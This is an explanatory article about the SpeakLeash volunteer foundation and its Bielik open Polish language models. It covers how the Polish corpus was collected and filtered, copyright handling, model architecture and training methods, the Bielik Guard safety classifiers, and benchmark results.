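# SpeakLeash and the Bielik open Polish language models

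## SpeakLeash and its Polish text corpus

SpeakLeash is a Polish volunteer project that collects Polish text for training language models. It began in 2022 as an informal group and became a foundation, based in Wrocław, in 2024. Its name imitates the sound of *spichlerz*, the Polish word for granary, and the project goes by both names. SpeakLeash and the Academic Computer Centre Cyfronet at AGH University in Kraków develop Bielik (Polish for "white-tailed eagle"), a family of language models that anyone can download.

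A language model predicts which piece of text comes next, using a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in small steps to improve the predictions. The first Bielik has about 7 billion parameters (7B), and the main later versions have about 11 billion (11B).

A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. A tokenizer works best for the languages its makers designed it for. In *Bielik 7B v0.1*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024) ran the preamble of the Polish constitution through the tokenizer of Mistral 7B, the French-made model from which they built the first Bielik. The Polish text came to 747 tokens and the official English version to 408.

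Training on plain text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to answer requests. Further training on requests paired with good answers turns it into an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots. If the developers publish the model's parameters, it has open weights, which lets others run it on their own machines or train it further. Open Future's *AI Speaks Polish* (2024), a case study drawing on interviews with the Polish developers, distinguishes open weights from full openness, where developers release more than the parameters.

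### Why Polish needed a collection of its own

Polish makes up very little of the training data of foreign models. Maciej Szymanski of SpeakLeash put its share below 1% for models such as GPT in a May 2025 conference talk, Infoshare's *From partners to passengers*, though this is best treated as a rough estimate. Bielik's creators explain in Cyfronet's *Bielik-11B-v2* that there is less Polish than English online. Commercial developers have also concentrated on a few languages with plentiful data. One expert told Open Future that even all the digital content ever created in Polish, including private archives, would not be enough to train a model to rival the largest ones. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while SpeakLeash's cleaned collection held about 180 billion in late 2024, a little over 1% of that.

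The project goes back to the summer of 2022, when Sebastian Kondracki, a programmer who had brought machine learning into banks and online shops, started writing to people in the BLOOM consortium on LinkedIn. BLOOM was an open multilingual model that left out Polish, and Kondracki asked how the consortium catalogued data and dealt with licences and copyright. Marszycki (2024) recorded Kondracki's account in *Chcemy, żeby dzięki naszym danym w Polsce powstawały duże modele językowe* for the trade magazine ITwiz. News of his questions spread, and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, contacted him. It said it might lend him the processors to train a Polish model if he could gather a terabyte of Polish text. Collection began in November 2022, according to SpeakLeash's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

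SpeakLeash modelled its corpus on The Pile, EleutherAI's large English dataset. It adopted The Pile's way of registering data, its compression method and its file format, and added a manifest for each dataset that lists its sentence, word and character counts, category, source and licence holder. Kondracki had complained mainly that open Polish text was scattered across institutions, in different formats and under different terms. The manifests let commercial developers select high-quality text whose licences permit commercial use, while non-commercial researchers can use the whole pool. SpeakLeash distributes the datasets through a small Python package.

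Before using a supercomputer, the volunteers trained a model with 1 billion parameters at home on their own graphics cards. Training took 40 days and cost 1,500 złoty in electricity. The model's output was incoherent, and Kondracki thought it was fit at most for making abstract memes. But he told Marszycki that the model and the first terabyte of text together made the group credible, and Cyfronet proposed joint research.

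### The volunteers, the foundation and Cyfronet

The community meets on Discord, a chat platform. Kondracki counted about 300 people in March 2024, Open Future counted more than 1,000 that November, and Szymanski reported about 3,000 for May 2025 in a talk that also put the number of active contributors at some 100. Most of these contributors work for Polish companies, but they also include researchers and students. "We made Bielik for free, in the evenings and on weekends", Remigiusz Kinas, one of the developers, says in Science in Poland's *We assume that business will use our AI responsibly*. Kondracki compared the group in early 2024 to a school football match in which everyone wants to attack and nobody wants to keep goal.

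The foundation was created because state archives and media companies wanted to hand over text but needed a legal entity to sign an agreement with, which an informal group could not be. Kondracki is now its president. The foundation has since made agreements with universities too. The University of Lodz's *Meet Bielik, the First Family of Polish Language Models Based on AI* (2025) announces one of them, a letter of intent on education and research.

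Cyfronet is a public computing centre that serves several thousand scientists, from chemists to astronomers. SpeakLeash shares the centre's Athena and Helios supercomputers with them. Cyfronet's staff also helped to build the data pipelines and the methods for testing models. Marek Magryś, who was deputy director when the second Bielik came out, now heads the centre (Rotkiewicz, 2026, *Po co Polsce własny model AI?*). For the corpus, Athena's ordinary processors mattered as much as its graphics cards, because comparing, sorting and cleaning more than a terabyte of text takes a lot of computation.

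### What the corpus holds

SpeakLeash began with existing web collections but found the quality of sets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, too low. So the volunteers built an index of the Polish-language internet and crawled it themselves. Members told Open Future that they had reached all the Polish text on the public web, a large claim that is hard to check. Their crawler now mainly collects resolutions, regulations and other official documents from government and municipal portals, and everyday language from discussion forums on topics such as cars, electronics and gardening. Many of the official documents are PDF files.

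Around the crawled text the project has gathered collections that other institutions made:

- court rulings, legal acts and official journals;
- the Parliamentary Discourse Corpus, a record of debates in the Polish parliament;
- Wikipedia, including the Silesian and Kashubian editions;
- scientific articles from Biblioteka Nauki (the Science Library);
- books and documents from the digital libraries Polona, Wolne Lektury and Europeana.

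For the 11B v3 model, SpeakLeash reports a single commercial licence, which covers about ten years of articles from ITwiz, the magazine that had interviewed Kondracki. The editor delivered them as Word files.

Kondracki put the collection at 1.5 terabytes in March 2024. That November, Open Future gave the same figure for the cleaned text and 15 to 20 terabytes for the raw data it came from, so cleaning removes at least nine-tenths of the data.

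The training mix for v3 is much larger. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) counts 428.6 million Polish documents, 54% of the total, but these are not all from SpeakLeash's own corpus, because the mix also draws on big outside collections such as HPLT, CulturaX and FineWeb. The project's two descriptions of the mix also differ slightly. The public summary puts Polish and English at about 90% of the data, while the document counts in the technical report add up to 75%. The summary does not give its unit, so the figures could both be right if Polish and English documents are longer than the rest.

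### From raw text to training text

Cleaning starts with damaged fragments, broken encoding and personal data. For the early models, the team removed physical addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and web links. The list for v3 adds PESEL numbers, the identity numbers Poland assigns to its residents. None of these lists includes personal names, but they give examples and may be incomplete.

The next step is to remove duplicates, including near-copies. Kondracki explained to Marszycki that a Polish statute may turn up in six versions that differ only in an "and/or", and that such differences hardly matter for a base model. Removing near-copies saves computation and lowers the risk that a model memorises a passage and repeats it word for word.

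The remaining text still includes a great deal of bad writing, and people cannot grade millions of documents by hand. For the 7B model, the team graded 9,000 documents and used them to train a classifier. Annotators marked each document HIGH or LOW, or MEDIUM if they could not decide. A program then computed 266 measures of each document's style, such as the frequency of verbs, nouns and punctuation marks. The team trained the classifier on these measures and the human grades using XGBoost, a method that builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier gives any new document a probability for each of the three grades.

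Two numbers describe how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of documents with a given label that deserve it; recall is the share of documents deserving the label that get it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 7B classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84. The team examined 1,000 documents by hand to choose a threshold, and decided to keep only documents whose probability of being HIGH exceeded 90%. They started with 18 million documents, chosen for topic and style, and ended with 22 billion tokens of Polish.

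For the next model, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues rebuilt the filter with 20,000 training samples and 150 measures (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025). Many of the new measures concern Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists, tables and code. The classifier's ratings matched those of the human graders on 94% of 1,500 test documents.

| Human grade | Test documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
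|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 682 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MEDIUM | 120 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| HIGH | 698 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The filter separates good text from bad very well but misses more than half of the MEDIUM documents. Mistaking MEDIUM for LOW doesn't affect the corpus, because the team keeps only text that scores as confidently HIGH. The only harmful errors are documents wrongly labeled HIGH, which made up about 4% of HIGH labels on the test set, and the 90% rule should catch some of those.

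A more serious doubt concerns the test set. Only 8% of it is MEDIUM, and the team selected the documents by hand. If borderline text is commoner on the open web, which seems likely, more of it will slip through than these figures suggest. (The 86% accuracy that Ociepa and colleagues quote for their smaller validation set looks like a slip. Their own table has 86% as the average precision, and the accuracy works out at 94% there too.)

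The choice of algorithm made little difference. The team compared about twenty set-ups, and the best XGBoost version beat LightGBM, another method of the same family, by less than half a percentage point of validation accuracy. The number of words missing from the vocabulary carries the most weight, followed by the share of words with non-alphabetic characters and the share of very common words such as "and" or "in". All of these measures describe the surface of a text, so the filter can accept false claims that are well punctuated and reject a useful forum post full of typing errors.

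The forum posts worry the team. In Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI rozwija możliwości. Twórcy Bielika mają ambitny plan* (2026), Kondracki describes work on forum material that the project has a licence to use and that contains real knowledge written in loose, colloquial language. Once tidied, this material can become sets of questions and answers.

Another small model screens the v3 data for five categories of harmful content: self-harm, hate, sexual content, crime and vulgar language. SpeakLeash excludes the text this model flags from the training set but acknowledges that some inappropriate text will remain.

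A separate classifier labels each document with one of 120 topics. The team trained it on about 32,000 labelled documents and tested it on another 3,595. It uses word counts, giving extra weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others, and picks the right topic 94% of the time. Most of its errors are between related topics, such as transport, cars and travel. The labels let the team balance the corpus across subjects and later help them write practice requests in many fields. Law and politics are the largest named topics at 8.8% each, while "Other" accounts for 23.3%.

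### Whose text it is

Ociepa and colleagues state that the v3 corpus contains copyrighted material and documents that may include personal data. SpeakLeash bases its rules on EU copyright law, which permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit. The team also checks each page's code for explicit mining reservations and reads the site's terms of service. For the 7B model, it had already removed documents from sites whose robots.txt allowed crawling but whose terms forbade training language models.

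If an owner objects later, SpeakLeash removes the text from the training data of all subsequent versions. It applies the same policy to datasets it has published, and records the restriction publicly. Removal does not change models that people have already downloaded, which were trained on the text and cannot be recalled.

These rules go further than the bare minimum, but the owner still has to know about reservations and make one. One person with a key role in building the dataset told Open Future that public web text is necessary but also a burden because its legal status is unclear, and that they would rather rely on libraries, archives and publishers.

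A website owner will have trouble finding out whether SpeakLeash crawled their site. The EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data since August 2025, according to the AI Office's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. SpeakLeash published one for Bielik 11B v3, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades such summaries, assessed it in March 2026. AIAL's *Bielik v3 11B Instruct* (2026) gives the summary 89.53% for transparency, a B+, and 71.11% for usefulness, a C+.

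The graders mainly faulted the summary for omitting the list of the most relevant domains crawled, which the template requires. SpeakLeash had instead described the sites by category, such as public bodies and thematic forums. The omission seems unnecessary, since Open Future had already named three of the largest forums, Kafeteria.pl, Gazeta.pl and Wizaz.pl, in 2024. The graders also took off points because the summary refers readers to outside technical papers for details of the public datasets. They gave it full marks for consistency, which is generous, because one field of the form gives May 2025 as the end of data collection and another gives November.

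### Books and photographs

Publishers are the obvious source of text without the legal uncertainty of web data, and some are willing to provide their books, but they often lack the right to do so. Kondracki explained in November 2026 that older contracts with authors were written without AI training in mind, so each author or heir would have to give permission. Kondracki proposes shared data resources and data cooperatives, in which rightsholders would pool their material. Rzeczpospolita does not indicate that any exist yet.

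Money is the other obstacle. When PLLuM, the state-funded Polish model project, asked publishers for content in 2024, the Polish Chamber of Press Publishers objected that the offer did not settle the licence or the payment, and urged the consortium to sign paid agreements. A volunteer project with a minimal budget would find such agreements even harder to afford.

SpeakLeash has asked the public directly for photographs for Bielik's next step, a model that handles images as well as text. Foreign models make mistakes with Polish images, much as they do with Polish text. Tokarz (2026), in *Polacy tworzą własną sztuczną inteligencję. Potrzebują miliona zdjęć, pomożesz?*, lists some of these mistakes: Silesian dumplings described as French macarons, Gdańsk's Neptune Fountain placed in Bologna, and the Polish comedy *Seksmisja* taken for Soviet science fiction.

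In July 2026 the foundation and Cyfronet released a phone app, *Obywatel Bielik* ("Citizen Bielik"), and appealed for a million photographs with correct descriptions. Users submit and describe pictures of places, dishes, monuments or everyday scenes. They can dictate the description, and Bielik corrects the grammar. The app has weekly goals, rankings and team challenges to encourage users to return.

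The National Digital Archives and the newspaper group Polska Press are contributing material and helping to check descriptions. The Archives had already agreed with Cyfronet and SpeakLeash to open up its photographs, maps and scans for this kind of training. Before the app came out, the public had sent just over 16,000 pictures through a website, less than 2% of the target.

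## How the Bielik models are built

Every Bielik model so far derives from another developer's model. The team takes a model with open weights, trains it further on a large body of text, much of it Polish (a step called continued pre-training), and then trains it to answer requests. In the table, an epoch is one full pass through the training text, and the context length is the number of tokens a model can process at once.

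| Version | Released | Starting model | Parameters | Training tokens | Languages | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B v0.1 | April 2024 | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.2B | 36 billion, two epochs | Polish, some English | 8,192 |
| 11B v2 | August 2024 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 11.2B | 198 billion, two epochs | Mainly Polish and English | 32,768 |
| 1.5B v3 | 2025 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.6B | 292 billion | Polish, some English | 8,192 |
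| 4.5B v3 | 2025 | Qwen2.5 3B | 4.8B | 292 billion | Polish, some English | 32,768 |
| 11B v3.0 | End of 2025 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 11.2B | 1.1 trillion | 32 | 32,768 |
| 11B v3.1 | November 2026 | Bielik 11B v3.0 | 11B | 500 billion more | 56 | – |

Ociepa and colleagues report that v3.0's training text contains five times as many tokens as v2's. Because v2 went through its text twice, processing nearly 400 billion tokens, the amount of training grew a little less than threefold.

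### Why Mistral, and on which computers

The team chose Mistral 7B for its benchmark results and its permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Ociepa and colleagues explain that they could not train a model from scratch because they had too little high-quality text and it would have taken far more time and computing power.

Training an existing model on a new language can erase abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The team mixes English text into the training data to limit this. For the 7B model, 22 billion of the 36 billion tokens were Polish and the rest were English. For v2, the Polish corpus supplied 90 billion of the 198 billion tokens.

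Cyfronet provided the hardware under a grant of computing time from PLGrid, Poland's academic computing network. The reports on the 7B model and v3.0 acknowledge the same grant. The 7B base model was trained on 256 Nvidia GH200 processors, each handling more than 9,200 tokens a second. At that rate, two passes through 36 billion tokens take about eight and a half hours, not counting experiments and failed runs, so preparing the text was much of the work.

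Version 3.0 needed a longer programme in three stages:

1. Over 1 trillion tokens in many languages, at a context length of 8,192.
2. About 50 billion tokens at the full 32,768, using only documents longer than 7,168 tokens.
3. Over 1 billion tokens at up to 65,536, with a method called YaRN that stretches the model's sense of position. The architecture table lists an extended limit of 131,072.

Training on short contexts takes less compute, so most of the tokens come in the first stage. During training, the team used separate machines to test saved copies of the model on Polish and English benchmarks. In their experience, a falling score usually means there is a fault in the data, and the score seldom recovers. After each stage, they averaged the parameters of several good copies in different combinations and continued from the best result.

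### From 32 layers to 50

Mistral 7B passes text through a stack of 32 layers, which share a design but have different parameters. To get a bigger model without starting afresh, the team used depth up-scaling. They copied the stack, cut the last seven layers off one copy and the first seven off the other, and joined the two:

2 × (32 − 7) = 50 layers

The new model runs through layers 1 to 25 and then through layers 8 to 32, so 18 layers occur twice. At the join, layer 8 receives the output of layer 25, which it never had to handle before, and the continued pre-training has to smooth this over. (In the reports on both v2 and v3.0, the team writes that it removed eight layers on each side. That would leave 48. The formula and diagram use seven, which gives the 50 layers the models have.)

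The resulting model's size follows from its architecture, which Ociepa and colleagues give in a table for v2. Version 3.0 has the same architecture. The model represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 41.9 million |
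| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million |
| All 50 layers | 50 × 218.1 million | 10.91 billion |
| Input and output vocabulary | 2 × 32,128 × 4,096 | 0.26 billion |
| Total | | 11.17 billion |

At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up about 22.3 GB. The team chose 50 layers so that the model would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

The model fits on the card, but only with fairly short texts. It stores 102,400 numbers, or about 0.2 MB, for every token it has read. A full context of 32,768 tokens therefore takes another 6.7 GB, more than the card has left. Processing a long document on one such card requires a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely, and SpeakLeash publishes several. One version of the 7B model, at roughly four bits per parameter, shrank the file from 13.5 to 4.1 GiB and chose the same most likely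 next token as the original 94% of the time.

### Fitting the tokenizer to Polish

Mistral's tokenizer needs many tokens for Polish text. This slows the model down, because it writes one token at a time, and uses up the context sooner. The team compared Mistral's tokenizer with others on the preamble of the Polish constitution. The APT4 tokenizer is the successor to APT3, which comes from an earlier small Polish model.

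| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Polish text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 747 tokens | 408 tokens |
| APT3 | 31,980 | 344 | 615 |
| Mistral and APT3 merged | 58,690 | 493 | 407 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 625 | 373 |
| APT4 | 32,000 | 375 | 631 |

The team tried a merged tokenizer for the 7B model. They added APT3's tokens to Mistral's, enlarged the model's input and output layers to match, and continued training. The resulting models did well on benchmarks but sometimes built Polish words from the wrong pieces. Both tokenizers form words by joining neighbouring pieces in an order learned from text. Because their vocabularies overlap, the merged tokenizer had conflicting rules about which pair to join. The team went back to Mistral's original tokenizer.

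For the small models described in *Bielik v3 Small*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, and replaced its tokenizer with APT4. A large vocabulary takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. At the 4.5B model's width, each vocabulary table would need about 311 million parameters with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, compared with 66 million with APT4.

Replacing a model's vocabulary leaves it without representations for many of the new tokens. These could start at random values, but the model would have to learn them all from scratch. After comparing several alternatives, the team chose FOCUS, which builds each new token's representation as a mix of those of a few existing tokens with similar meanings. They also duplicated the outermost layers to give the model room to adapt. Depth up-scaling had already taken the 4.5B model from 36 layers to 2 ×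 (36 − 8) = 56, and the duplicates brought it to 60. The team trained only the duplicated layers and the token representations for the first 56 billion tokens, then trained the whole model.

The 11B v3.0 kept Mistral's tokenizer because it had to support more than 30 languages, and APT4 handles English poorly. The team later made a Polish edition by fitting APT4 to the finished model with only 20 billion more tokens of training. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. They trained only the vocabulary tables and the two layers at each end for the first 4 billion tokens. Judging by the preamble, the same context now holds about 20,000 Polish words instead of 10,000, while the model scores less than two points lower on SpeakLeash's own leaderboard. That seems worthwhile for someone who works only in Polish.

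In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) made a smaller model differently, by cutting down v3.0. Working with Nvidia, they removed whole layers and narrowed the feed-forward parts, which reduced the model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion parameters. (The 11.04 billion matches the total above if one of the two vocabulary tables is left out.) They then trained the small model to reproduce the large one's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the single correct token. The small model kept about 90% of the original's performance and ran up to 50% faster.

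### Learning to answer

Turning a base model into an instruct model takes up to three stages, and the team added them over time.

| Version | Requests with answers | Preference pairs | Problems with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B v0.1 | 2.3 million | – | – |
| 11B v2 | Over 20 million | 72,000 | 143,000 (v2.6) |
| 4.5B v3 | Over 19 million | 126,000 | 12,000 |
| 11B v3.0 | 20 million | 114,000 | 143,000 |

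The 1.5B model had the first two stages; the team describes the third only for the 4.5B. Minitron went through all three.

No large open set of Polish requests with good answers existed for supervised fine-tuning, so annotators wrote some by hand. For the 7B model, the team also generated a request and an answer from each of a million articles. Half of the examples came from public English collections.

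Such a mixture varies in quality, so the team gave each example a weight *w*:

loss = −*w* × Σ log *p*(next token of the answer)

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Handwritten examples and the two English collections received a weight of 1.0, generated examples that a person had corrected received 0.7, and unchecked generated examples received 0.5. Because the weights depend on where an example came from, a bad item in one of the English collections still counts in full.

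Answers also differ in length, and a batch of long ones contains more tokens to learn from. The team adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to match:

adjusted rate = LR × √(*T* / *BS*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the batch and *BS* is a baseline number of tokens. With the team's peak rate of 0.000007 and a hypothetical baseline of 100,000 tokens, a batch of 400,000 tokens doubles the rate to 0.000014, and a batch of 25,000 halves it to 0.0000035. The team used both techniques for the 7B and v2 models, and the adaptive rate for the small v3 models. For v3.0 it reports a constant rate and does not mention the weights, so the two techniques may not have been essential.

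In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same request, one marked as better. For version 2, people and language models wrote the pairs, and two large models scored each answer from 0 to 10. The team threw out pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, swapped the labels where the "worse" answer scored higher, and reviewed the rest by hand. Version 3.0's 114,000 examples include more mathematics, longer conversations and the use of outside tools.

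The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage. It tries to increase the following margin:

margin = log(*p*_new(better) / *p*_old(better)) − log(*p*_new(worse) / *p*_old(worse))

A weakness of DPO is that the margin can grow even while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. DPO-Positive, the variant the team adopted, subtracts a penalty whenever the better answer loses probability. Suppose the better answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the worse answer's by 3. The DPO margin is −1 + 3 = 2, which counts as an improvement. With the team's penalty factor of 2.5, the DPO-Positive result is 2 − 2.5 × 1 = −0.5, which counts as a decline. The team tried several other methods on Polish benchmarks, and DPO-Positive did best.

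**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it scores each answer as:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

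If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, two right answers out of eight give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal when choosing problems.

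Version 3.0's 143,000 problems cover mathematics, logic, science and tool use. The program checks the final answer in mathematics, the chosen option in science and, in tool use, whether the model called the right function with the right inputs. These checks don't cover the reasoning, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the full reward. The team also used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, to stop the model from padding its answers.

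### Reasoning and tools

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Making Bielik LLM Reason (Better)*, Trybus, Bartnicki and Kinas (2026) first gave Bielik v2.3 logic puzzles. The model sometimes solved short ones, but it made mistakes when they added more conditions and had trouble dropping its first assumptions when they changed the puzzle halfway.

The team first tried reinforcement learning on the 4.5B model with eight Nvidia H100 processors on Athena, then moved to v2.6 with 32 GH200s on Helios, and finally built v2.6-R, a model that reasons in Polish. A system message, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, switches its reasoning on or off. Reasoning clearly helped, as v2.6-R scored 56% on the team's own test, against 45% for both v2.6 and v3.0. But Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, reached 68%, and the best models reached 87%. Bielik lost some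 points because it ran out of tokens before it finished. The team has kept v2.6-R for internal research.

Bielik v3.1 added reasoning that users can switch on or off. Malinowski reported the new version on 10 November in *Bielik rozumie już 56 języków. Polski model AI jest teraz znacznie potężniejszy* (2026). It still has 11 billion parameters, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026). It also adds languages including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Georgian. According to eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1*, the model can call outside functions and return answers in a fixed structure that other software can read. Combined with reasoning, this lets it carry out a task in several steps, such as handling an airline customer's request.

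It came with two additions. A "decision adapter" lets Bielik sort information and make simple choices. For example, Bielik could recognise that a question needs current data and start a web search. Bielik DFlash is a draft model meant to speed up answers without making them worse. A draft model guesses several tokens ahead using little compute, and the main model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. This saves time when the guesses are good, because checking several tokens at once is much faster than writing them one by one.

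### Bielik Guard

The preference training for v2 targeted style and formatting, and the team states that safety was not the focus. The team offers separate safety classifiers that can screen user messages and model answers. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents two such classifiers, with about 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters. Both cover five categories: hate and aggression, vulgar language, sexual content, crime, and self-harm.

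More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, giving each text seven or eight ratings. The classifiers are trained to predict the share of raters who chose each category rather than a yes-or-no label, so a text that two-thirds of raters found hateful is treated differently from one that all of them found hateful.

On real user prompts, 77.65% of those the smaller classifier flagged were harmful, and it wrongly flagged 0.63% of harmless prompts. For HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish classifier of the same size, the figures were 31.55% and 4.70%. The first version of the smaller classifier overreacted to mentions of crime, so the team made it flag prompts less readily. This lowered the share it caught in a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, from 70% to 56%. The larger classifier caught 71%, so it is the safer choice where missing a harmful request matters more than speed.

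### A model on the team's own architecture

The team next plans to build a model with more than 100 billion parameters. In Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI chce wejść do europejskiej czołówki. Twórcy ujawniają plany* (2026), Kondracki says it will use the team's own architecture instead of starting from Mistral's parameters. He expects this to give the team more freedom and let it enter competitions that require an original architecture.

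It also means losing the head start that made the earlier models affordable. Mistral had already learned English and much general knowledge before the team began, and a new architecture cannot simply reuse its parameters. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters need 200 GB of memory, or nine of the graphics cards that Bielik 11B was designed to fit on. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training it on as much text as v3.0 would take about ten times the computation. Kondracki already counts Poland's shortage of GPUs and slow public funding among the main obstacles.

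## What the benchmarks show

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. SpeakLeash relies most on its own benchmark, the Open PL LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models on Polish tasks. The leaderboard covers reading comprehension, text classification and short answers, but not conversation, which the team tests separately.

### How the leaderboard works

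Most of the tasks are multiple-choice. In polemo2, the model labels a customer's review of a hotel, a product, medical care or a university as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. In 8tags, it sorts social media headlines into eight topics, such as film, food and sport. PolQA takes its questions from the television quiz *Jeden z dziesięciu* ("One out of Ten"), and the model has to write the answer, with or without a passage to consult. A program compares the answer with the correct one using Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other.

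There are two ways to score a multiple-choice task. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a Polish exam benchmark from outside SpeakLeash, uses a simple version of this method. Its prompt contains a question, four options labelled A to D, and the words "The correct answer:". A program then takes the most probable option as the model's answer. This works even for a base model. In the other method, the model writes its reply freely and a program looks for the answer in it.

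The leaderboard's documentation is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The average combines 23 scores, because nine sets of questions count twice, once for each method, and five count once. SpeakLeash runs every task with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and again with five (five-shot). The scores below are five-shot. By default, the team leaves out the chat template, the formatting that an instruct model expects around a request. This omission may put some instruct models at a disadvantage.

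A raw percentage can mislead, because a model can score well on some tasks by always giving the commonest answer. SpeakLeash therefore adjusts each score for the result that this strategy would get. The documentation lists these baselines but no formula. The usual one is:

normalised score = 100 × (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose a model labels 80% of polemo2 reviews correctly. The baseline for the main set of reviews is 41.6%, so the normalised score is 100 × (0.80 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 65.8. On Belebele, a reading test with a baseline of 27.9%, the same 80% comes to 72.3. A model that always gives the commonest answer gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. (In their paper on the Polish tokenizer, Ociepa and colleagues describe the baseline as random choice. That would be 25% for polemo2's four labels, so the documentation's account fits the numbers better.)

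### From the first Bielik to version 3

Ociepa and colleagues give the following averages for instruct models in their report on v3.0.

| Instruct model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2411) | 123B | 69.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7B | 67.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6B | 66.40 |
| **Bielik 11B v3.0** | 11.2B | 65.93 |
| **Bielik 11B v2.3** | 11.2B | 65.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6B | 65.49 |
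| **Bielik 11B v2.6** | 11.2B | 64.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.8B | 62.24 |
| **Bielik 4.5B v3** | 4.8B | 56.13 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7.2B | 45.95 |
| **Bielik 7B v0.1** | 7.2B | 44.70 |

Bielik v2.3 scored 21 points higher than the 7B model, level with Llama models six times its size. Bielik v3.0 is only 0.22 points ahead of v2.3. A difference that small means little, since an 8-bit compressed version of v2.3 tested by Ociepa and colleagues scored 65.76, slightly above the original. In the same test, a version at roughly four bits per parameter, which can run on more modest hardware, lost less than one point. Only the most compressed version fell sharply, to 52.09.

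The v3 base model scored 55.16, lower than v2's 58.14. The v3 report does not explain the drop. One possible cause is that its training was spread over 32 languages. Another is that v2's pre-training text included requests and answers meant for fine-tuning, which probably helped its base model with question-and-answer tasks.

In April 2024, the first Bielik base model averaged 29.38 on the leaderboard, just below the 30.67 of Mistral 7B v0.1, the model the team had built it from. But Bielik was much better at predicting Polish text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 123, compared with Mistral's 857. The team warns against ranking models by perplexity, but a gap this large suggests that Bielik had learned a lot of Polish that tasks such as sorting headlines don't measure.

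SpeakLeash made Polish MT-Bench, a conversation test, by translating an English benchmark, checking the translation and giving it Polish settings, so that a holiday in Hawaii became one in Masuria. Each task has two turns, and GPT-4 grades the replies on a scale up to 10. Only replies in Polish earn credit toward the final score. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 averaged 6.56 but used Polish only 31% of the time, which cut its score to 2.05. The first Bielik used Polish 89% of the time and scored 5.40, and v2.3 scored 8.56.

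Training the first model in Polish made it much worse at English. Its base version averaged 49.98 on the English Open LLM Leaderboard, compared with 60.97 for Mistral 7B v0.1. On MMLU, a general knowledge test included in that average, the score fell from 64.16 to 43.20. The English part of the training text was supposed to limit this catastrophic forgetting. The 11B models avoided it. The v2 base scored 65.87 in English and v3 scored 68.45, both above the 60.37 of Mistral 7B v0.2, though their extra layers may account for some of the difference.

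### What version 3 improved

Version 3.0 improves most clearly in European languages other than Polish. The table compares the instruct versions of v3.0 and v2.6, the last v2 model.

| Test | European average, v2.6 | European average, v3.0 | Polish, v2.6 | Polish, v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | 51.5 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 69.0 |
| Belebele (reading) | 68.67 | 82.98 | 79.22 | 82.11 |
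| FLORES (translation, BLEU) | 13.58 | 19.22 | 15.77 | 18.54 |

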